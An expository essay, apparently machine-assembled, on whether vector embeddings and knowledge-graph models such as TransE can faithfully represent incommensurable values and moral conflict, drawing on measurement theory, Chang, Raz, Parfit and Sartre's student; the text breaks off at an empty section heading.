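# Can vector embeddings faithfully represent moral conflict and incommensurable values?

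## What is an embedding, and when does it represent something faithfully?

An embedding assigns each item in a collection a vector, or list of numbers, so that a computer can work out relations among the items from their vectors. The items may be words, pictures, documents or possible actions. Search engines use embeddings to match pages to queries, and large language models convert text into vectors in order to process it. The method assumes that geometric relations between vectors, such as closeness, will match the relations people care about. This works well for many kinds of similarity. Moral philosophy is a harder case, because many philosophers hold that some values share no common scale, and that some conflicts between duties leave a real duty unmet whatever the person does. Whether vectors can represent such conflicts depends a good deal on what "represent" means.

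### From items to vectors

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea of an embedding to 1957 work by Osgood and colleagues. They described the emotional meaning of words on three scales: valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much control). A word's three scores make it a point in three-dimensional space.

| Scale | "courageous" | "music" | "heartbreak" |
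|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 8.0 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Arousal | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Dominance | 7.4 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two words is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers on each scale. "Courageous" and "music" differ by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, so they are about 0.95 apart. "Courageous" and "heartbreak" are about 6.69 apart. Another way to compare two words is the dot product, which multiplies their numbers on each scale and adds the results. It is 140.5 for "courageous" with "music" and 78.0 for "courageous" with "heartbreak". Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which depends only on their directions. Jurafsky and Martin call it the standard measure of similarity in meaning. The cosine is 0.998 for "courageous" with "music" and 0.89 for "courageous" with "heartbreak".

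Modern systems derive a word's numbers from text rather than from hand ratings, on the principle that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times, near "strawberry" 60 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" appears near "digital" 1,670 times and near "cherry" twice. Each word's row of counts is already a vector. Current methods learn shorter vectors, in which a single coordinate usually has no agreed meaning. Words are close together in such a space when they appear in similar contexts, and words for two opposed values may appear in much the same contexts.

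Distance, dot product and cosine are all score functions, which are formulas that turn two or more vectors into a number measuring how strongly a relation holds. A relation like "better than" either holds or does not, so somebody has to choose a cut-off for the score. Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024) point out in *Knowledge Base Embeddings* that a fixed cut-off is often hard to set, so people mostly use scores to rank candidate facts.

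### A metric is only one kind of score

Talk of "semantic space" suggests that everything must be expressed as distance, which has to meet strict conditions. A distance function, or metric, gives every pair of points a non-negative number and follows three rules. The number is zero only from a point to itself, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the direct route from a to c is never longer than the route through b.

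The psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that human judgments of similarity obey these rules. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), he reported that people judged North Korea more similar to "Red China" than Red China to North Korea, which breaks symmetry. He also adapted an example from William James to challenge the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky did not call this a refutation, because the inequality concerns sums of distances and people report only rough degrees of similarity. The example still suggests that such judgments are hard to represent on a single map. *Similarity Field Theory* (2025) gives a similar example with lion, cat and household pet, and suggests cosine in a shared embedding space as one measure that could fit it. But cosine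 limits how dissimilar lion and pet can be. If lion and cat have a cosine of 0.9, and so do cat and pet, then the cosine of lion and pet cannot fall below 0.62, because the angles between directions obey the triangle inequality even where the cosines do not.

A vector space supplies lists of numbers that one can add and scale, but the score function is a separate choice and need not follow the three rules. The dot product, for example, is not a metric. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) notes that it fails the triangle inequality and reflexivity. In the table above, the dot product of "music" with itself is 132.9, but with "courageous" it is 140.5, so by this measure "music" is more like "courageous" than like itself. This cannot happen when every vector has length one, as in nearly all leading retrieval systems. Dot product and distance then rank pairs in the same order.

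Other scores are deliberately asymmetric. One such score subtracts the first coordinate of b from the first coordinate of a. Swapping a and b reverses its sign, so it can represent the direction of a relation like "better than". TransE, an early model for databases of facts, makes distance directional by adding a vector for the relation to one of the two items before measuring. Tversky's own replacement for distance counts the features that two things share and subtracts the features peculiar to each, weighting the two subtractions separately, so swapping the items can change the result. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) adapts that formula so that a network can learn it by gradient descent, the usual training method. A proof that no distance can capture some moral relation would therefore leave open whether vectors could capture it with another score.

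### When numbers mirror the world

Measurement theory has a precise account of when a representation is faithful, worked out for lengths and weights long before anyone trained a language model. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, begin with things one can do without any numbers. Lay two rods side by side, flush at one end, and see which sticks out at the other. Put two objects on the pans of a balance and see which pan drops. A numerical scale f represents the ordering when

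f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a is at least as long (or as heavy) as b.

The numbers must also reflect how objects combine. Two rods laid end to end, or two objects on the same pan, must receive the sum of their separate numbers. Eddon's *Quantitative Properties* states the same two-way condition for mass.

A faithful representation is a map under which a relation holds among the items if and only if a stated relation holds among their vectors. The map must preserve every true relation and add no false ones. Assigning the number 5 to every rod meets only the first requirement. Whenever one rod is at least as long as another, its number is at least as great, but the numbers also imply that the shortest rod is at least as long as the longest. Different items may still share a value in a faithful representation, as two rods of equal length do. Mathematicians call a map that preserves relations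 in both directions a strong homomorphism, the term used in Rizza (2025). Bourgaux and colleagues give a matching condition for databases, under which the embedding makes a statement true exactly when the statement follows from what the database contains.

Numbers can represent the lengths of rods because rods meet certain conditions. Their ordering by length is transitive, which means that if a is at least as long as b, and b is at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c. The ordering is also connected, which means that of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other. The total length of combined rods doesn't depend on their order, and enough copies of a short rod will together be longer than any long one. Luce and Suppes treat these as conditions that the objects must meet before this representation can exist.

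For values, the disputed condition is connectedness. Many writers assume that if two things can be compared, either one is greater or they are equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks this assumption has had little scrutiny, and in *Three Dogmas of Normativity* she traces it to a habit of treating value as if it were a scientific quantity. Whether or not Chang is right, under measurement theory anyone who assigns numbers to values has to show that values behave enough like lengths to be measured that way.

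The definition also needs to require that the relation among vectors be simple and fixed in advance, such as "greater than", "closer than" or "inside this region". Eddon imagines numbering kinds of shoe, 1 for sneakers, 2 for dress shoes and so on, and calls the result artificial because the order of the numbers reflects nothing about shoes. Without the restriction, a scheme like this could be made "faithful" to any relation by giving every item its own number and listing which pairs of numbers are related. That would make faithfulness uninteresting, since the list is just a lookup table.

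Even with a suitable score function, the vectors may have too few coordinates. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied search systems that give each document and each query one vector and return the k documents with the highest dot products. They asked how many coordinates d such a system needs if every possible set of k documents out of n is to be the right answer to some query, with a clear gap 2γ between the scores of the right documents and the rest. The answer is at least

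log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. Each set needs its own query vector, those vectors must keep a minimum distance from one another, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many. For pairs out of 100 documents, with γ at 0.1, the bound is 4 coordinates.

In practice, vectors needed more coordinates than the theoretical bound requires. When Weller and colleagues dropped the language model and fitted the vectors directly to the correct answers, 100 documents took more than 18 coordinates. Training data can't explain that result, since the vectors were fitted to the answers themselves, but the fitting procedure may be partly responsible, along with the geometry. Real models also failed a test made of sentences as simple as "Jon likes apples". Still, the limit concerns very many combinations, and a dilemma between two options needs far fewer coordinates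 than the roughly 4,096 in the largest embeddings used in research.

### Sartre's student

The standard example of a hard moral choice comes from the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's 1945 lecture, *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1956). During the war, a pupil asked him for advice. The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he badly wanted to avenge him. His father was inclined to collaborate. His mother, deeply hurt by the death and by her husband's leaning towards collaboration, lived alone with the young man, who was her only consolation. He could leave for England and join the Free French, or stay and help her to live.

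Staying was sure to do some good, but only for one person. Going would serve a whole nation but might come to nothing, because he could wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up in an office filling in forms. Sartre saw a conflict between two moralities, one of personal devotion and one of wider scope but more debatable validity, and argued that neither Christian teaching nor Kant's ethics could decide between them. He told the student that he was free and had to choose.

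The student can join the Free French (A) or stay with his mother (B). A+ is joining with a somewhat shorter wait in Spain, and B+ is staying with a little more money for the household. A+ is plainly better than A, and B+ is plainly better than B, but it is much less clear that either improvement settles the choice. The slight improvement is a later addition to the story. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supposes that the student could contribute a little more to the fight, and judges that he would still have no preference. On that reading, the two options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

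Wang also stresses that this is a relation among options, not among the objectives behind them, so the options are what need vectors. An embedding of the words "patriotism" and "family" is not an embedding of A and B, and it may represent the words well but still misrepresent the options. If Wang's reading is right, then in a faithful embedding of the four options, the relation that stands for "better than" must hold from A+ to A and from B+ to B. It must not hold, in either direction, between either version of joining and either version of staying. The embedding also must not represent the four options as equals.

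### Storing, mirroring and choosing

"Representing moral conflict" can mean just storing the information that two values conflict. An embedding does this if any method can recover that fact from the vectors. This is a weak requirement, which even the numbered shoes would meet.

Mirroring also requires the geometry to reproduce the structure of the conflict, under a rule fixed in advance. Bourgaux and colleagues discuss a small case in which an embedding can store the facts without mirroring their structure. In a moral version of the case, there are two values, loyalty to country and loyalty to one's mother. Each conflicts with the other and is compatible with itself, and a general rule says that no pair is both conflicting and compatible. These statements are consistent. Suppose a method represents each value as a point and each relation as a convex region in the space of pairs, which means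 the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. If country is at 0 and mother is at 1, the conflict region must contain (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it also contains their midpoint, (½, ½). The compatibility region must contain (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the same midpoint. The regions therefore overlap and break the rule, but the embedding can still get all four facts right because neither value is at ½.

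The same thing happens wherever one puts the two points, and in any number of dimensions. ExpressivE, a published method of this type, can store any set of facts and enforce rules of exclusion, but it cannot always do both in one embedding. The problem comes from convex regions, not from geometry in general, since plain distance can represent the example with 1 between the two values and 0 from each to itself.

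"Conflict" in a database is a simpler notion than conflict in ethics. Wikidata, the public database behind Wikipedia, has hundreds of "conflict with" constraints, which Bourgaux and colleagues interpret to mean that two descriptions cannot both apply. The student, by contrast, faces a conflict because both claims on him do apply.

Choosing is a separate achievement, which requires the system to produce a decision that respects the conflict. A system can choose without mirroring the conflict. Wang describes how the planner in a self-driving car adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgment. A system can also mirror a conflict without choosing. In a study of liver transplants that Wang reports, researchers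 simulated hundreds of allocation policies and discarded every policy that another one matched or beat on all counts. The remaining policies traded total deaths against fairness between regions and other outcomes, and the researchers left the choice among them to transplant policymakers.

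## What makes two options incommensurable?

Each liver policy that remained after the researchers' comparison did better than each of the others on at least one measure. That alone does not make the policies incommensurable, because a policymaker who knew how many deaths a given gain in fairness was worth could still rank them all. Philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for two different things, having several values and having options with no ranking.

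### Many values, one ranking

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. Isaiah Berlin, one of its best-known defenders, argued that fundamental values such as justice and mercy, or happiness and knowledge, cannot all be fully realised together. For example, someone who discovers a spouse's infidelity gains knowledge but loses happiness. Berlin concluded that a political ideology with a single fundamental value will sacrifice the others. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reports that Berlin called such values "incommensurable", but he was describing incompatibility, and a choice between incompatible values can still be easy. Suppose the student's mother had another child at home who looked after her well. Devotion to her and loyalty to his country would still be different values that he could not fully serve together,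 but few people would find the choice hard.

Ranking does not require a common unit either. The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek geometry. No unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, but the diagonal is still longer than the side. Chang points out that one can similarly rank things first, second and third without any unit for the gaps between them.

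Hard choices may not need more than one value. Some philosophers argue that pleasure alone has aspects that can't be reduced to one another, such as the sharp rush of hearing good news and the slow pleasure of an afternoon on the beach.

An embedding can therefore have separate coordinates for patriotism and devotion and still misrepresent the student's choice. If we decide which option is better by adding up each option's coordinates and comparing the totals, we rank every pair of options, however many values the embedding includes.

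### Better in what respect?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes incommensurable options from incomparable ones. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable if no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation describes how things are, as "better than" does, while "not better than" only rules something out. The two terms apply to the same pairs if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only positive relations, but if there is a fourth, some incommensurable options are comparable.

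Philosophers use "incommensurable" differently. Joseph Raz, whose work started much of the modern debate, used it interchangeably with "incomparable". Ruth Chang prefers to reserve it for abstract values that lack a common unit. James Griffin also applied it to "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another, even though trumping makes options easy to rank.

Every comparison is made with respect to something, which philosophers call the covering consideration. Staying with his mother makes the student more certain to do some good, while joining the Free French might let him help more people. The two options can be incommensurable only with respect to something broader, such as what he has most reason to do. So an embedding needs a separate "better than" score for each consideration, or at least some way to make the score depend on which consideration is being used.

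Two items are noncomparable with respect to a consideration when it does not apply to them. The number four and the colour blue are noncomparable in tastiness, and nobody has to make a hard choice between them on that ground. But any two vectors of the same length have a dot product, so an embedding will return a score for this pair just as it would for two soups.

Some philosophers think values can be ranked in the abstract, so that human life is worth more than a good dinner. Chang answers with an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen and sometimes goes out for a fine meal. In Chang's view, the doctor has not misjudged the worth of human life. If that is right, we could not work out how to rank her options from a ranking of the words "life" and "dinner".

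### The small improvement argument

Raz imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and the natural next thought is that they must be equally good. The small improvement argument is meant to exclude that. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, quote a version of Chang's in which the improvement is ten dollars of salary:

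1. The clarinet career is neither better nor worse than the legal career.
2. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is better than the clarinet career without it.
3. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is not better than the legal career.

If the two original careers were equally good, the better-paid clarinet career would also be better than the legal career, because it is better than the original clarinet career. That contradicts the third premise, so the original careers are not equally good. Since neither is better than the other, they are incommensurable.

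The argument assumes only that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that one option is "better" than another when it is at least as good as the other but the other is not at least as good as it. Lengths satisfy both assumptions, and rods never produce this pattern, because if two rods are equally long, adding a millimetre to one makes it longer than the other.

The second premise is hard to deny. The first is plausible because the careers differ in so many ways that ranking either one higher would reflect a bias. An extra ten dollars barely changes those differences, so whatever supports the first premise also supports the third. Similarly, if neither joining nor staying is better for the student, it would be odd for a slightly shorter wait in a Spanish camp to decide the matter.

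The measurement theorist R. Duncan Luce had published a version of the argument about preferences in 1958, before Raz, and credited it to Howard Raiffa. But Raz treated the pattern as a test. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) quotes him calling the possibility of such a one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability". He added that the mark might sometimes be missing, because two options could be incommensurable even though anything better than one was also better than the other. So when a small improvement to one option doesn't make it better than the other, that is good evidence of incommensurability, but the options weren't necessarily equal if the improvement does make it better.

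### Improving either side

Raz's test improves only one option, but in the student's case the result is the same whichever option we improve. Joining with a shorter wait (A+) is not better than staying (B), and staying with a little more money for the household (B+) is not better than joining (A). In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) requires that in such cases one can improve either item without making it better than the other.

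The two-sided version is a stricter test of any proposed representation. Joshua Gert suggested giving each item a range of numbers instead of a single number, and counting one item as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Overlapping ranges then represent hard cases. Suppose joining has the range 3 to 8 and staying has the range 2 to 6. Staying can improve to a range of 6.5 to 7.5, which lies wholly above its old range but still overlaps with joining, so the choice remains hard, as the test requires. However, any improved version of joining must lie wholly above 8, and therefore above the whole range for staying, so even the slightest improvement to joining settles the choice.

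Changing the numbers does not help, because any improvement to the option with the higher top end makes it beat the other. If the top ends are equal, improving either option has this effect. If we had tested the representation only by improving the option of staying, it would have looked faithful.

### Could there be a hidden ranking?

The premises of the small improvement argument are judgments about hard comparisons, and such judgments can be wrong. If joining is in fact slightly better than staying, the first premise is false, and the options only seem incommensurable because we don't know which is better. As Chang states the worry, the argument works best for very different items, which are also the ones people find hardest to compare, so perhaps all that anyone can rationally conclude is that they don't know how the items compare. The philosopher Donald Regan maintained that one of the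 three familiar relations always holds, at least for the kind of goodness that G. E. Moore wrote about.

Ordinary ignorance should shrink as people learn more, but learning more often doesn't make these cases easier. Epistemicism, the theory that every vague word has an exact boundary nobody can discover, would explain why. On this view, a man stops being bald at some exact number of hairs, and no amount of counting and reflection will reveal it. If "better" works like that, there may be an exact length of wait in Spain at which joining and staying are equally good, with joining better if the wait is shorter and staying better if it is longer.

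This reading keeps the ordinary logic of "better", and a single number could represent the true ranking. Its drawback is that one in a series of tiny improvements, perhaps an hour off the wait, must change which option is better. Epistemicism alone also does not establish that the ranking is complete. Exact but unknowable boundaries could enclose a range of cases in which neither option is better and the two are not equal. Anyone defending a hidden complete ranking needs a further reason to think that there are no such cases.

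### Is "better" simply vague?

On the vagueness view, it is indeterminate which option is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald, so there is no hidden fact to discover. Elson argues for this view in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* with the example of Katie, who is choosing between a trip to see polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba, and a cheaper one to the beaches of Florida. Neither seems better overall. Adding 5 Swedish kronor (about 50 euro cents) to the price of the Churchill trip makes it worse than it was, but comparing it with the Florida trip is as hard as before.

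Elson's explanation is that excitement and money have no exact exchange rate. Baldness is similar, since it depends on how many hairs a man has, how thick they are and where they grow. If he loses fifty hairs, there is no exact answer to how much thicker the rest must become for him to be just as bald as before. Everybody already accepts this kind of vagueness, and Elson argues that it accounts for the main features of incommensurability, so anyone who thinks incommensurability involves more than vagueness needs to give a reason.

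Rabinowicz makes the idea precise using supervaluationism, a standard theory of vagueness. A vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, each of which draws its boundaries exactly. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. In the student's case, each sharpening would fix an exact exchange rate between the war effort and his mother's needs. On every sharpening, joining with a shorter wait is better than joining. On some sharpenings joining is better than staying, and on others it is worse. But on every sharpening joining is better than staying, worse, or equally good, so it is true that one of these three relations holds, even though it isn't true of any particular one that it holds. The first and third premises of the small improvement argument are then neither true nor false, so the argument does not establish its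 conclusion.

Two options can be definitely unequal even when it is vague which one ranks higher. In another of Elson's examples, country A has 20,000 more 57-year-old men than country B, and B has 10,000 more 50-year-old men than A. The countries are otherwise alike, their military strength depends only on the number of men of military age, and 57 is a borderline case of military age. A is ahead by 10,000 if 57-year-olds count, and B is ahead by 10,000 if they don't. It is therefore indeterminate which country is stronger, but they are definitely not equal.

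John Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. His argument depends on his "collapsing principle": if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then it is true that x is better than y.

Suppose the student's prospects with the Free French improve step by step until joining is plainly better than staying. If joining and staying are incommensurable across some zone of these improvements, the zone's upper edge is presumably blurred. At that edge there is a version of joining, A*, for which it is indeterminate whether it is better than staying or merely incommensurable with it. Staying is definitely not better than A*, because it was not better than even the poorer versions of joining lower in the zone. It also isn't false that A* is better than staying. The collapsing principle then implies that A* is better than staying,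 so the edge is not blurred. Broome rejected the zone because he found it harder to deny that its edges would be blurred. Rabinowicz notes that, strictly, the argument rules out only definite incommensurability.

The argument's weak point is the collapsing principle. Erik Carlson imagined two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equal in every quality that definitely makes someone a good philosopher. Alf also has greater rhetorical skill, but it is indeterminate whether rhetoric counts. So Beth is definitely not the better philosopher, and it is indeterminate whether Alf is. The collapsing principle implies that Alf is better, which seems wrong because nothing has settled whether rhetoric counts. Broome replies that it may be impossible for a feature's contribution to value to be indeterminate in this way.

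That reply does not answer a second counterexample, from Dorr and colleagues, which concerns only weight. A sculptor is partway through soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue is definitely not lighter than the original bronze, and it is not false that it is heavier, so the principle implies that it is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Both conclusions can be true only if some of the crown belongs to the statue and some does not, which is plainly not the case.

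Broome's proof therefore fails, but Elson's case for the vagueness view never relied on it. Chang has a different objection to that view. Stipulating that a borderline man counts as bald leaves nothing to find out about whether he is bald, but stipulating that one of two careers is better seems to leave open how they really compare. Elson counts Chang's objections among the main challenges to the vagueness view. This one depends on whether we can trust the feeling that the question is still open, and someone who already holds the vagueness view has little reason to trust it.

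### A rule built into "more" and "as"

Dorr and colleagues defend complete comparability on linguistic grounds. They argue that, for all genuine comparatives, if two things can be assessed for a quality at all, one has it at least as much as the other.

Part of their evidence is how people reason. Anyone told that "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" would infer that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incommensurable, that inference would be a mistake, because Taylor's might not be as good even though Kyle's isn't better. Yet people make such inferences freely, even about papers, dancing and other things judged on many dimensions.

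A further argument starts from a premise that is hard to dispute: a good career is better than one that is not good. Suppose a series of clarinet careers, each paying ten dollars less than the one before, runs from good careers to ones that aren't good. At some point in the series, a good career is followed directly by one that is not good. If incommensurability is as common as its defenders think, some legal career should be incommensurable with both of these neighbours. But if the legal career is good, it is better than the lower neighbour, and if it is not good, it is worse than the upper one. So no option can be incommensurable with careers on both sides of the line between good and not good. The same reasoning applies to the lines for "very good" and "extremely good", and each added line further limits which options can be incommensurable.

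The argument assumes, as Dorr and colleagues acknowledge, that every career either is good or is not, even in borderline cases. It also requires the remark about good careers to hold without exception. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) disputes the arguments that start from that principle, so the matter is not settled. Dorr and colleagues think incommensurability seems so plausible because of vagueness. People say that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they are not equally funny, much as they say that a man is not bald but not *not* bald. On this account, they mean "not definitely" in both cases.

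Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about "better", some relations between options will be incomplete. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* may be more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, in which case neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues accept such examples but reply that compound phrases of this kind are not genuine comparatives. "At least as good for France and for his mother" is a compound of the same kind. Neither joining nor staying is at least as good as the other on both counts, so an embedding of this compound relation must leave the pair unranked.

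### Rough equality

Griffin and Parfit took a middle position, that the options can be compared, but only in an inherently rough way. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The Novelist is no worse a candidate than the First Poet, and no better. The Second Poet has a slight edge over the First, but it doesn't follow that the Second Poet also beats the Novelist. Parfit explains this by saying that the First Poet and the Novelist are only roughly equal, or, in his later phrase, "imprecisely" equally good.

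According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit thought that the imprecision in "roughly equal" was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". He did not mean vagueness or ignorance. The phrase also doesn't imply here, as it usually does, that the difference is small or the choice unimportant.

Rough equality is not transitive. The First Poet is roughly equal to the Novelist, and the Novelist is roughly equal to the Second Poet, but the Second Poet is better than the First. An embedding that put roughly equal candidates at the same point would put all three at the same point and fail to show that one poet is better than the other.

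Philosophers disagree about how rough equality relates to rival views. Chang interprets it as one thing being better than the other by no precise amount, which would make it a variety of the familiar relations. Griffin and Parfit, who founded the view, also drew different practical conclusions from it. According to Chang, Griffin would treat roughly equal options as if they were equal, while Parfit would treat imprecisely equal ones as if they were incomparable.

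### Parity and the chain of sculptors

Chang proposes a fourth basic relation, parity. Two items on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. In the standard example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal in creativity, but it also seems wrong to call them incomparable. Chang thinks people overlook parity because they treat value like a scientific quantity measured in real numbers, which can only be greater than, less than or equal to one another. Rabinowicz defines parity more permissively, counting two items as on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one.

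Chang argues for parity by elimination. If hard cases are not due to ignorance or vagueness, and the items are comparable, then a fourth relation must hold between them. To show that they are comparable, Chang uses the chaining argument, which Elson (2014) sets out step by step in *Heaps and Chains*. It begins by comparing Mozart with Talentlessi, an imaginary and terrible sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative, so the two are comparable. Next comes a chain of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in one respect, ending with one as creative as Michelangelo. Chang's key premise is that if two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, and therefore with Michelangelo.

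The reasoning resembles the ancient sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. A person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes someone rich, so a person with a million pounds is not rich. The usual explanation for this false conclusion is that "rich" is vague. Elson suspects that "comparable with Mozart" is vague in the same way.

Chang anticipated the worry and argued that hard cases are not borderline cases of "better". Elson answers that this overlooks the possibility that Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable but the boundary of incomparability is vague. Some mediocre sculptors would then be borderline cases of "comparable with Mozart", and the chain would pass through them to incomparability without any step that clearly creates it. If the boundary is sharp, one small step does create incomparability, which Chang's key premise denies. The argument would then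 depend entirely on defending that premise, and the chain would add nothing. Boot also rejects the premise and agrees with Raz that such options are incomparable.

Elson does not claim to have refuted parity. We can tell that the reasoning about money went wrong because we already know that a millionaire is rich, but nobody knows independently that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Still, the chaining argument is meant to rule out incomparability, and without it, the argument by elimination leaves both incomparability and parity possible.

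### A checklist for faithful representation

Since none of these readings has won the argument, an embedding may be faithful on one and unfaithful on another. Five properties separate them:

- **Non-equality.** The embedding does not represent joining and staying as equally good.
- **Insensitivity to small improvements.** A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, but neither version of joining is better or worse than either version of staying.
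- **Sensitivity to large improvements.** A good enough version of joining is better than staying, and a bad enough version is worse, as Talentlessi is worse than Mozart. There may be exceptions. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines variants of the argument that use huge improvements in place of small ones.
- **Fuzzy boundaries.** As joining improves, there is no exact step at which it becomes better than staying. A score with a fixed cut-off always creates such a step.
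- **Parity as distinct from incomparability.** The embedding has a positive sign for "on a par", so that a missing "better than" relation does not have to stand for both.

The table's vagueness row includes the position of Dorr and colleagues, and the last row is Raz's view that no positive relation holds.

| Reading | Non-equality | Small improvements | Large improvements | Fuzzy boundaries | Parity distinct from incomparability |
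|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden ranking | Required unless the options happen to tie | Can tip the balance, at a point nobody can identify | Decisive | No: exact but unknown | Not needed |
| Vagueness | Equality must not be definitely true | Make neither option definitely better | Decisive | Required | Not needed |
| Rough equality | Required | Settle nothing | Decisive | Possible | Needs its own sign for rough equality |
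| Parity | Required | Settle nothing | Decisive | Possible | Required |
| Incomparability | Required | Settle nothing | Usually decisive | Possible, though Broome disagrees | Not needed |

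## Which relations can knowledge-graph embeddings not express?

Some embeddings cannot pass this checklist however they are trained, because their score function cannot express relations with the required logical properties. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (London, capital of, Britain). A knowledge-graph embedding learns vectors for the items and relations, usually to predict missing facts, and its score function combines them into a number for how plausible a triple is. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a test graph called FB15k, which has 14,951 items, 1,345 relations and 483,142 training triples. The same methods would work on a moral graph containing triples such as (honesty, conflicts with, kindness).

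### How TransE merges values

TransE treats a relation as a movement through space. As Niu (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, explains, the vectors of a true triple should satisfy

head + relation = tail.

If the "capital of" vector leads from London to Britain, it should also lead from Paris to France. A triple's score is the distance from the sum of its head and relation vectors to its tail vector, and a smaller distance means the triple is more plausible.

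Suppose a moral graph says that honesty conflicts with kindness and with loyalty. Let h, k and l be the vectors for the three values, and c the vector for "conflicts with". If the embedding represents a relation by adding its vector, an exact fit requires h + c = k and h + c = l, so kindness and loyalty have the same vector. *Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem with "Billie Jean" and "Thriller", which get the same vector because Michael Jackson published both.

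Conflict also runs in both directions, so k + c = h. Adding this to h + c = k gives 2c = 0, so c is zero and all three values share a point. The model therefore represents each value as in conflict with itself, and kindness as in conflict with loyalty, though the graph contains neither fact.

Modelling incommensurability as an equivalence relation would be a serious error, because it would turn incommensurability into equality. "Equally good" is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is symmetric and transitive and that everything bears it to itself. Incommensurability is also symmetric, since if joining is incommensurable with staying, staying is incommensurable with joining. But it is irreflexive, meaning that nothing bears it to itself, because every option is exactly as good as itself. It is also not transitive, since A and A+ are each incommensurable with B but not with each other.

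### Does tolerance help?

Training rarely produces an exact fit, so it is fairer to judge TransE with some tolerance. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, count a triple as valid when its score is no greater than a cut-off for its relation. Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function*, argue that the usual proofs against TransE are inaccurate because they assume an exact fit, and show that TransE can represent a symmetric relation with a non-zero vector if the cut-off is greater than the vector's length.

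A model that adds a vector c to one value and measures the distance to another can represent symmetric conflict while giving each value its own position. Suppose honesty conflicts with both kindness and loyalty, which don't conflict with each other. Put honesty at (0, 0), kindness at (1, 0) and loyalty at (−1, 0), let c be (0, 1), and count a conflict when the first value plus c is within 1.5 of the second. Honesty plus c is (0, 1), which is 1.41 from both kindness and loyalty. The reverse distances are also 1.41, so both conflicts hold in both directions. Kindness plus c is 2.24 from loyalty, and the reverse distance is the same, so the model gets every pair of different values right.

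But honesty plus c is only 1 away from honesty, so the model treats honesty as conflicting with itself and scores this false conflict better than the real ones.

No choice of vectors avoids the problem. Let d be h − k and let g be the cut-off. Conflict in both directions requires c + d and c − d each to have length at most g. Their average is c, so by the triangle inequality c also has length at most g. When TransE pairs a value with itself, the value cancels out and the score is the length of c. Every value therefore conflicts with itself, even one that conflicts with no other value. A separate cut-off for each triple would avoid this, but it would be a lookup table of the kind discussed earlier.

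In TransE, the length of the relation vector c is the same for every item, so either every item has a given relation to itself or none does. *On The Expressive Power of Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2024) lists this among the model's limits. Conflict may well be a relation that only some values have to themselves. Loyalty to one friend can clash with loyalty to another, whereas being honest with one person seldom requires lying to someone else.

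This failure may show up in ordinary tests. Nayyeri and colleagues trained TransE with a tolerant loss on WN18, a graph of relations between words in which symmetric relations are common. TransE ranked the right answer in the top ten 94.5% of the time, but its mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the right answer's position) was only 0.687. TransComplEx, a variant that can give different self-pairs different scores, reached 95.5% and 0.922 with the same loss. TransE may have had the lower mean reciprocal rank because it often ranked an item itself just ahead of its true partner.

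### Restrictions on the whole family

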